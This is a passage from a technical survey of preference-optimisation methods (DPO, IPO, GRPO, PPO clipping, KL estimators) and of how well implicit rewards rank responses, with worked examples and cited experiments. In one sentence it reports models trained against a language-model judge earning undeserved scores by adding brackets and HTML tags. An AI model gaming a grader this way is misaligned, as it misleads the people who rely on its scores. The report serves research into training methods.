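4. DPO and reward-based training therefore have the same objective only if the best policy favours the chosen response in every pair. Otherwise, DPO keeps raising the odds of the chosen response, while reward-based training stops at a finite value.

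The first two steps follow from the closed-form solution. The earlier example of a political question violates the proposed condition, so it can test the other two. The neutral answer's reward is 1 higher than the left-leaning answer's, but with β = 1 the best policy still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of judges choose the neutral answer. If m is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers, DPO's average loss is

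−0.73 log σ(m) − 0.27 log σ(−m)

The derivative of the expected loss is σ(m) − 0.73, which is zero at m = 1, the true difference in reward. DPO therefore stops at the same policy as reward-based training, with 77% left-leaning answers. The calculation doesn't use the reference model's odds, so the result holds whichever answer that model makes more likely. The two methods also reach the same policy when there are more than two responses, because the closed-form policy minimises the expected loss on every pair at once.

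The proof reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that judges always label a pair the same way. It starts from the closed-form policy, raises the odds of the chosen response slightly and shows that the loss falls. In the example, this argument works only if nobody chooses the left-leaning answer.

| Difference in implicit reward | Loss if all judges choose the neutral answer | Loss if 73% do |
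|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

This part of the proof doesn't use the fact that the best policy favours the rejected response. The same steps would therefore show that the closed-form policy isn't DPO's minimum even for pairs that satisfy the condition. That would contradict the other half of the theorem, which does use Bradley-Terry probabilities. An appendix acknowledges that DPO's substitution is valid whichever response the best policy favours, but it still places DPO's optimum at infinite odds, which is correct only for one-sided labels.

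A strong preference in the reference model can persist even when the reward is correct, as in the political example, and DPO's loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected response. In one preference dataset, 45.5% of pairs violated the researchers' condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1.

That percentage is hard to interpret. The average reward difference was 0.02, or 0.20 after dividing by β. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.02 means that judges choose the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably on some other scale. The reference model's log-odds also had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, and length and wording alone can change the log-probability of a whole response by tens of nats. With such a wide spread, nearly half the pairs would fail the test even if the log-odds were unrelated to quality.

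The researchers' alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus for favouring the chosen response. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The advantage was larger when the researchers deliberately made the reference models worse by fine-tuning them on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and CPO between 24.3% and 27.6%. But the bonus changes the objective, so a CPO model's log-ratios reflect the bonus as well as the judges' reward.

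Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, raise a different objection to the influence of the reference model. They define the ideal policy as one that matches the judges' preferences in proportion. If 80% of judges prefer A to C and the reference model already produces them at the ideal odds of four to one, DPO with β = 1 raises the odds to sixteen to one. They prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is ideal. Their objection is to DPO's target rather than its derivation, since sixteen to one is the correct answer under the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty.

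### One label for each pair

Some public datasets contain only one judgement for each pair. The observed preference is then 100%, even if other judges would have disagreed. DPO's loss on that pair, −log σ(m), keeps falling as m grows and has no minimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that, in this case, the policies that drive the loss towards its lower limit don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. Raising β therefore no longer keeps the trained policy close to the reference model.

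The chosen response doesn't have to become likely either. In the three-response example, suppose the only judgement prefers A (helpful and safe) to C (a refusal). A policy could give A a probability of one in a million, C one in a trillion, and B, the harmful response, the rest. The reference model gives A and C equal probability, so with β = 1 the difference in implicit reward is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. The loss is about one millionth, although the model nearly always gives the harmful response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* cites Fisch and colleagues (2024), who found this kind of divergence, often with near-zero probability even for preferred responses.

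Training rarely goes this far. Developers stop after a few passes, and judgements on similar pairs can partly balance each other. IPO avoids the divergence by giving the change in log-odds a finite target. Its loss for each labelled pair is

( log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

If all judges agree and β is 0.1, the odds of the chosen response rise by at most a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The reference model therefore still affects the result when every pair has only one label.

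### Responses that nobody compared

Repeated judgements solve the problem of one-sided labels but give no information about responses outside the comparisons. Suppose many judges compare A with C, 80% choose A, and nobody sees B. DPO with β = 1 again sets the odds of A against C at four to one, but its loss is the same whether B has probability 1% or 99%.

An explicit reward model's estimate of B's reward is also a guess, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty limits the effect of a wrong estimate. If the estimate lies between the rewards of C and A, B's final probability lies between 38% and 71%. DPO has no such limit. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why by deriving the DPO loss from a problem that applies the KL restriction only to responses in the dataset.

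B's final probability therefore depends on how training proceeds. If the model had a separate logit for each response, gradient descent would raise A's logit and lower C's by the same amount, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09. In a real network, changes to shared parameters could raise or lower B's probability.

Theorists express the need for broad data as a coverage condition. According to Gopalan and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO can reliably find the best policy only if there is a fixed limit on the ratio between a response's probability under any policy the model can represent and its probability under the reference model. The counterexample with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 meets this condition with a limit of 3, because the reference model gives each response a probability of one third and no policy can more than triple that. DPO still fails, so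 coverage is not sufficient for a model with limited parameters.

**DPO can lower the probability of chosen responses, as described earlier**, because its loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. This isn't always a problem. In the earlier example, the combined reward from the helpfulness and safety stages favours C over B, but C still falls from 20% to 17% because A, the best response, gains. At the exact optimum of a KL-penalised stage, the lost probability goes to responses with higher rewards, but DPO with incomplete comparisons doesn't guarantee this.

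Asadi and colleagues prove that both responses tend to lose probability at the optimum of their alternative problem, so gradient descent alone doesn't explain the effect. The final version of their method (Asadi et al., 2026) limits how much probability can move between the chosen and rejected responses. DPOP's penalty has a similar purpose, but in Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample the average reward still falls, though to 1.97 instead of 1.90, and the model still favours y₁ over y₂.

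### Limits imposed by training

Early stopping, weight decay and other ordinary training choices also restrict the policies that a model can reach. Hu, He and Wipf prove that DPO and RLHF can then have different optima, even if RLHF uses the true reward. RLHF's error is β times the policy's divergence from the best policy, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. DPO's error is the loss of accuracy in predicting choices, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Both errors are zero at the unrestricted optimum, but if training can't reach it, the two methods may produce different policies.

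Hu, He and Wipf tested this by training a policy over three responses with each objective, adding the same weight-decay penalty to both. The two results were almost identical without the penalty and differed considerably more as it grew.

*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such constraints may obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF. The earlier workshop version, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, claimed more strongly that the derivation's foundation "no longer holds". The later wording is more accurate, because a constraint that still allows the best policy needn't change the result. Kong and colleagues also derive DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem that doesn't involve RLHF. DPO's success in practice is therefore weak evidence that its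 implicit reward is the one behind the judges' choices.

This problem is difficult to avoid when each pair in a dataset has only one label. The implicit rewards diverge unless early stopping or some other limit keeps them finite, in which case their size partly reflects when and how training stopped.

### Preferences that no single reward can represent

The Bradley-Terry model places all responses to a prompt on one scale, so the majority preferences it predicts can't form a cycle. But a group can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

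No reward can reproduce these preferences, so DPO again finds the nearest fit. If judges compare each pair equally often, the three fitted rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. If they compare A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, A's fitted reward is 0.59 higher than B's, with C halfway between. This puts A above C, although most judges prefer C to A. An unrestricted policy doesn't help, because the limit comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

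Even without a cycle, the fitted reward can misrepresent what judges value. Suppose that 60% of judges value A above B by 2, and 40% value B above A by 4. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, about 54% of all choices favour A, so the fitted reward is higher for A, even though B's average value is higher by 0.4. DPO and two-stage training can agree exactly on this fitted reward, as Gölz and colleagues' result implies, and both would then favour A.

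IPO's reward for a response is the probability that it beats one drawn from the reference model. This reward exists for any pattern of preferences. With the cyclic preferences and reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the rewards of A, B and C are 0.57, 0.50 and 0.43. A has the highest reward because it usually beats B, the most common response. If an earlier stage had made C the most common response, B would have the highest reward. A stage's reward therefore depends on the reference model as well as the judges' preferences, so changing the order of stages can change the rewards.

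*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, takes a statistical approach to the same weakness. Its method is consistent, meaning it converges to the right answer with enough data, if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. It can therefore still converge when judges' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the reference policy is correctly specified.

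## When the training algorithm optimises something else

Even with a correct reward and an unrestricted policy, the derivation describes a trained model only if the training algorithm maximises average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence. Most reinforcement-learning methods used in 2025 and 2026 maximise something else. Some rescale the reward as the model improves, some compute the wrong gradient for the KL penalty, and some have no KL penalty.

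### How PPO limits each update

A program can't sum over every response, so policy-gradient methods sample responses from the model and give each an advantage, its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. They raise the log-probability of responses with positive advantages and lower it for those with negative advantages. As Shen and colleagues show, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to one.

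Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the responses come from an old policy, π_old, that differs slightly from the current one. PPO corrects for this by weighting each advantage A by the ratio ρ = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x). It also clips the ratio and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range by the nearest limit. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the two cases. If A is positive, the expression is A × min(ρ, 1 + ε), and if A is negative, it is A × max(ρ, 1 − ε). Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave a response a probability of 0.20. If the response was good, nothing is gained by raising its probability above 0.24, and if it was bad, nothing is gained by lowering it below 0.16.

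According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), clipping is meant to discourage large moves away from the old policy and to avoid samples with high ratios, which make the gradient estimate noisy. Clipping affects the path of training more than the policies it can converge to, because once the policy stops changing, π and π_old are equal, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

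### GRPO's reward changes with the policy

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used for its R1 reasoning model, instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and sets

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers correctly with probability p. In a large group, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 99%. So the same correct answer counts about five times as much relative to a wrong one once the model has improved from 50% to 99%. This contradicts the premise that a response's reward doesn't depend on the policy.

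Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, ask which policies GRPO's update would leave unchanged. For large groups, these stationary policies satisfy

**π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / ( 1 − (r(x,y) − r̄)/(βσ) )**

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. The effective penalty strength is βσ, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on responses with the same reward. The formula isn't exponential because of how GRPO estimates the KL divergence.

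In the three-response example with β = 1, the helpfulness stage would leave refusals at 3.0% instead of 5.9%. The log-ratio for A would exceed that for C by 2.10, although the true reward difference is 1.39. The result would be the same if the helpful answers had a reward of 0.01, because dividing by σ removes the scale of the reward. With groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so only the order of the rewards matters.

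GRPO can also override the reference model far more strongly than the exponential formula. Vojnovic and Yun prove that with two possible answers and large groups, the better answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²) if the reference model gave it any nonzero probability. At β = 0.04, the default in a popular software library when they wrote, this bound is 99.8%. Under the exponential formula with rewards of 1 and 0, an answer that started at one in a trillion would reach only about 7%. In practice, training would have to sample the answer first.

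Mroueh analyses GRPO with an exact KL penalty instead. If each round reaches its optimum and π_ref stays fixed, each round exponentially reweights π_ref, but with a reward that depends on the previous policy's success rate. In the example with β = 1, refusals would fall from 20% to 2.0% after one round, 0.02% after two and practically zero after three. With β = 5, they would settle at about 12%. Correcting the penalty alone therefore doesn't restore the original solution. Vojnovic and Yun show that developers must also stop dividing by the standard deviation.

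**The division also changes how much each prompt counts.** *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, without a KL penalty, the choice of advantage determines which function of p training maximises, averaged over prompts. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, maximises p. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers maximises something close to log p, and GRPO maximises something close to arcsin √p. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO therefore weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours very easy and very hard prompts.

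Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") removes the division. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that its average gradient is then (G − 1)/G times the gradient of p, where G is the group size. With eight responses per prompt, this only shrinks each step by an eighth.

Removing the division brings training closer to the stated objective but doesn't always give a better model. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 58.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems when the division used a separate standard deviation for each prompt, 55.7% when it used one shared by all prompts, and 54.1% with plain REINFORCE. These are averages over three runs, with a spread of about one point.

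### Estimating the KL penalty

The KL divergence is an average over all responses, so programs estimate it from samples. Three estimators are common, usually computed for each token and added up:

- K1 = log(π/π_ref)
- K2 = ½ (log(π/π_ref))²
- K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

For the example model after the helpfulness stage, they give these values:

| Estimator | A or B | C | Average over the model's responses |
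|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.16 | −1.22 | 0.081 |
| K2 | 0.013 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| K3 | 0.013 | 1.18 | 0.081 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples, so many developers prefer it. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient.

Changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response appears, and the true gradient of the average is the sum of these two effects. Differentiating the estimate as part of the loss captures only the change in the estimates, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the change in how often responses appear.

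For K1, the change in the estimates averages to zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds only noise and no penalty on average. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, produces the gradient of the forward KL divergence. With an ordinary reward, training then leads to the forward KL optimum given earlier instead of the exponential one, as it did in the paper's simulation with 100 possible responses.

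K2 is the opposite of K3. Its average is wrong, but its gradient is correct when it is used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient.

Real training introduces two further errors. First, a penalty applied separately to each token ignores how that token affects the divergence of later ones, so it gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. Second, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO's penalty lacks the ratio needed to correct for responses sampled from an old policy.

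Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with responses sampled from the current policy.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
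| K3 in the loss | forward KL for each token | stable |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better models. With β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's accuracy over the other version by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a correct gradient, because the same β can impose penalties of different strength in the two versions, and both did better with a smaller β.

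The error matters less while the model stays close to its reference, where the forward and reverse divergences are nearly equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, using K3 in the loss gave similar rewards to the correct gradient at the same divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL divergence, which starts out large. The correct gradient reduced this divergence steadily, but using K3 in the loss reduced it little.

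### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers avoid these problems by dropping the penalty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, relies on clipping alone, and developers often run Dr. GRPO the same way. The usual reason, given in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, is that learning complex reasoning often requires moving far from the initial model. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without the penalty, and note that Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

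Their experiments with Qwen2.5 models suggest that the choice should depend on how easily a model can exploit the reward.

| Source of the reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, general instructions | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Exact check of mathematics answers | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Language model judging mathematics answers | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

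The first row shows win rates against reference responses, and the others show accuracy. With the exact check, the penalty mainly slowed learning, though at 1.5 billion parameters the two versions were almost equal, at 72.9% and 72.4%. With the judge, the model lost most of its ability when trained without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw models get undeserved scores from the judge by adding brackets and HTML tags.

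Without a penalty, any model that never refuses is optimal in the example, whether it always gives A, always gives B or mixes them. The objective therefore no longer determines the final probabilities, which depend on the path training took.

### Many small steps

In one idealised case, the exponential form survives without a penalty towards the reference model. Suppose each update maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous iterate. Each update is then a stage with a freshly reset reference, so by additivity T updates give

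**π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(T r(x,y)/β)**

This is the optimum of one stage with penalty strength β/T. Stopping early therefore acts as a penalty, and every further step weakens it. Three repeats of the helpfulness stage at β = 1 leave refusals at about 0.4%. Long training also magnifies tiny differences in reward. If A's reward were only 0.01 higher than B's, after 1,000 steps A would be about 7,000 times as likely as B, although it started a third as likely. In the limit, only the responses with the highest reward remain.

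Real updates aren't steps of this kind. Suppose the model has a separate logit for each response. An ordinary policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes the logit of y by

η π(y|x) (r(x,y) − r̄)

The extra factor π(y|x) appears because training reinforces a response only when it samples it. A and B have the same advantage, but B appears three times as often, so its logit rises three times as fast. Following the exact gradient in very small steps until refusals reach the same 0.4% gives a very different result:

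| Kind of step | A, helpful and safe | B, helpful and harmful | C, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised | 0.249 | 0.747 | 0.004 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.004 |

The odds of B against A rise from 3:1 to about 16:1, although both receive the same reward. An investigator who took the log-ratios as rewards would conclude that training had favoured the harmful answer. The same effect can put a common good response above a rarer, better one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, because for a single prompt it changes only the speed of the updates.

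As with fine-tuning, shared parameters and the optimiser will change the size of this effect in a real network. Sampling also slows training as mistakes become rare. When refusals fall to 0.4%, about 97% of groups of eight contain none, so those groups have zero advantages and produce no update.

Procedures that have the same optimum can also give different results in training. Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with keeping it fixed. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no single value of β matched them with a fixed reference.

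### Whether clipping implies a KL constraint

Oh et al. also use log-ratios to score models trained with DAPO-style methods, and offer Proposition 2 of their paper as justification. The proposition is that if π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for every token a and preceding text s, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 nats when ε = 0.2.

The bound is correct, but clipping doesn't satisfy its condition, which is a limit on the ratio to π_ref. PPO and GRPO clip the ratio to π_old, which is a new policy for every batch. With ε = 0.2, a rare token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 in one batch, 6 in ten batches and 80 million in a hundred. Because the limit usually applies to each token separately, the probability of a 20-token response could rise by a factor of 38 in a single batch.

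Even the limit for one batch isn't strict. Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further, but updates for other responses change the same parameters and can still push it past the limit. If developers make only one update per batch, as Ackermann and colleagues did, the ratio is 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping never takes effect.

**A limit on the KL divergence wouldn't be enough anyway.** The exponential formula describes only the policy with the highest reward within a KL budget. In the example, the optimal policy for β = 1 refuses 5.9% of the time and is 0.081 nats from the reference model, but a policy that refuses 37% of the time can be equally close.

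Maximising the reward under Proposition 2's condition doesn't produce the exponential form either. If ε = 0.2 and each response is treated as a single token, the best policy lowers refusals from 20% to 16%, the lowest value allowed. It would do the same if a refusal had a reward of −100 instead of 0, so the log-ratio doesn't measure how bad a refusal is. A's probability could be anything from 0.16 to 0.24, with B making up the rest. Log-ratios from clipped training may still be useful scores, but Proposition 2 doesn't show that they equal advantages.

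### Reward models retrained between rounds

Ackermann and colleagues describe another way to keep a learned reward model accurate as the policy changes. Developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training and use them to update the reward model. This method goes back to Christiano and colleagues (2017) and can be expensive.

If the reward model stays fixed within each round, every round is an ordinary stage with its own reward. The rewards add up if developers update the reference after each round, but only the last reward affects the optimum if they keep the original reference.

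Suppose A and B should receive equal rewards, but the first reward model mistakenly gives B an extra 1, and the second corrects this. With β = 1, the first round raises the odds of B against A from 3 to about 8. The second round leaves them there if the reference is reset between rounds, because the corrected model scores A and B equally, but returns them to 3 if the reference is fixed. A more accurate reward model therefore doesn't undo an earlier mistake unless training also goes back to the original reference model.

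Over many rounds with resets, an error that every reward model shares grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as the true reward does. Independent errors grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the true reward gradually outweighs them.

### Which algorithms fit the derivation

The table compares each algorithm's objective with the one in the derivation. Even an algorithm whose objective matches closely must train long enough to approach its optimum.

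| Algorithm | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or REINFORCE with a fixed reward and K1 in the reward | close | the gradient is correct if the responses come from the current policy, and nearly so if they come from a recent one |
| DPO | close under strict conditions | the policy must be flexible enough, and the data must contain repeated judgements that cover the relevant responses |
| Dr. GRPO with K3 in the loss | rough | the penalty is close to the reverse KL only near the reference model |
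| GRPO with K3 in the loss | rough | the stationary policy ranks responses to one prompt correctly, but the reward's scale varies with the prompt and the policy |
| GRPO, Dr. GRPO or DAPO without a KL penalty | none | the final probabilities depend on the route and length of training |
| Any method with K1 in the loss as its only penalty | none | the penalty's average gradient is zero |

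## Whether the implicit reward ranks responses well

The log-ratio between two models might be a useful score even when training departs from the derivation. The simplest test is how often it gives the better of two responses to the same prompt the higher score. As noted earlier, this test requires neither β nor log Z(x), and random guessing would get half the pairs right.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of explicit reward models and DPO models trained on the same preference data. The two did equally well on new pairs from the training dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. When each kind of model labelled new responses for two further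 rounds of DPO, the final win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones. However, the DPO models had two passes over the data at a lower learning rate and the explicit models had one, so the form of the score wasn't the only difference between them.

### Two scores from one language model

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models that share the same starting models, data and loss, so they differ mainly in how they compute the score. The explicit version computes it from the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers the network produces after processing a prompt and response. The implicit version uses β times the log-ratio.

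They started from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each training run three times. One set of runs used 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback, and another used 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions. Both versions learned to rank more than 99% of their training pairs correctly. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the chat responses without changing their meaning. The table shows average accuracy on tests of 200 pairs.

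| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | new chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | the same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | the same pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | the same pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
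| Mathematics | new pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward model did better on chat after training on chat, but the implicit one did as well or better on most tests in a new domain. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on a response's particular words. They also count new chat pairs as a mild change of wording, since these resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words.

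The paraphrases and translations only partly support this conclusion. Paraphrasing lowered both accuracies by about the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit version and 6.7 for the implicit one. The implicit version's accuracy was closer to guessing to begin with, so it lost 46% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 26% for the explicit version. Translation hurt the explicit version more. In French, the explicit version lost 42% of its advantage and the implicit version lost 21%. With 200 test pairs, differences of a few points are uncertain, but if the implicit version were more sensitive to wording, translation should have hurt it more.

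The difference is much larger on the RewardBench mathematics test. After training on other mathematics problems, the explicit version ranked almost every pair correctly, while the implicit version was close to guessing. After training on chat, the implicit version was far better on the same test. Razin and colleagues classify the test as a change of wording in the first case and a change of domain in the second. But the two mathematics datasets may differ in more than wording, and they do not explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better in a new domain.

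### How training on one word affects its synonyms

To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues calculate how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer changes. For the explicit version, the change is

Δr(x′,y′) = η g ⟨h(x′,y′), h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)⟩

Here h is the hidden representation, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in roughly the same direction. The score of y′ therefore rises if its representation is closer in direction to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Representations tend to reflect meaning, so this can happen even if y′ shares no words with the chosen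 response.

For the implicit version, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one token a from y′ and one token b from a training response. Each term is the inner product of the representations of the text before the two tokens, multiplied by

ρ = 1[a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ_v π(v | context of a) π(v | context of b)

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Terms from the chosen response count positively and terms from the rejected one negatively. If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive. If they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, as with synonyms, ρ is usually negative.

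For example, suppose a model answers a question with one of four tokens, and a training pair has "yes" as the preferred response and "no" as the rejected one. A small training step raises the logit of "yes" and lowers the logit of "no" by the same amount. The last column shows the change in each log-ratio as a multiple of that amount.

| Token | Probability before the step | Change in log-ratio |
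|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| "certainly" | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| "no" | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| "nope" | 0.1 | −0.2 |

"Certainly" means the same as the chosen answer, "yes", but it loses exactly as much probability as "nope". An explicit score would rise for "certainly" if the network represented it much like "yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed representations. The implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses. The explicit score eventually ranks correctly every such pair that the widest-margin separator of the training representations ranks correctly.

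The next experiment used longer responses and let the representations change during training. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses always agreed. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

At 2% accuracy, the implicit reward ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which is worse than the theorem predicts. The wording of the examples may be responsible. Two of the four rejected training responses began with "My", as in "My judgement: no", and none of the chosen ones did. Both paraphrases that expressed agreement also began with "My", as in "My response would be certainly". If training lowered the implicit reward of responses that begin with "My", these paraphrases would be ranked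 too low. The result is consistent with the implicit reward depending on individual tokens, but the test contained only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, so the 2% doesn't show how accurately implicit rewards rank paraphrases in general.

### Recognising a correct answer without being able to produce one

Other researchers had suggested a different explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards. Raising the implicit reward of a correct response also raises its probability, so the model apparently has to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. If producing them is harder than recognising them, the model might judge responses less accurately.

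Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank correct responses above incorrect ones without the model becoming likely to produce a correct one. The implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). Suppose β is 1 and correct responses start with a total probability of one in a trillion. Multiplying their odds by 20 puts their implicit reward about 3 above that of incorrect responses, but the model still almost never produces a correct response.

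The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard in general. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected one was not. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 such pairs.

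| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit version was at least as good at recognising valid routes, but it never produced one when the researchers sampled one answer for each of the 1,200 networks, so its true success rate is probably below about 0.25%. The theorem alone wouldn't have ruled out learning to generate valid routes, because the researchers used β = 0.01. With a β that small, a score margin of 1 would allow the probability of correct answers to grow by a factor of e^100. DPO can leave most of the probability on responses that nobody compared.

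On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the explicit and implicit versions remained when the explicit score used the average representation over the whole response instead of the last one. It also remained when the implicit score left out the reference model. Razin and colleagues also asked the language model whether a response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on chat, this method reached 71.4% on new chat pairs, much closer to the explicit version than to the implicit one. The problem therefore comes from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

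### Requests for a particular style

Explicit models also did better in a test of released models. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected 1,097 tasks, each with four acceptable responses in different styles, and wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation that suits a community workshop for teenagers. A good reward model should rank a different response first when the prompt changes.

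The study compared an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the Tulu 3 family, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. They picked the best of four responses 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, respectively. A score that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get 50% and 25% on these two tests, so the DPO model did only slightly better. The best of the study's 24 models, also an explicit one, reached 70.0% and 49.3%. The Tulu models are public releases rather than matched training runs like those of Razin and colleagues, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

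### Scores for individual reasoning steps

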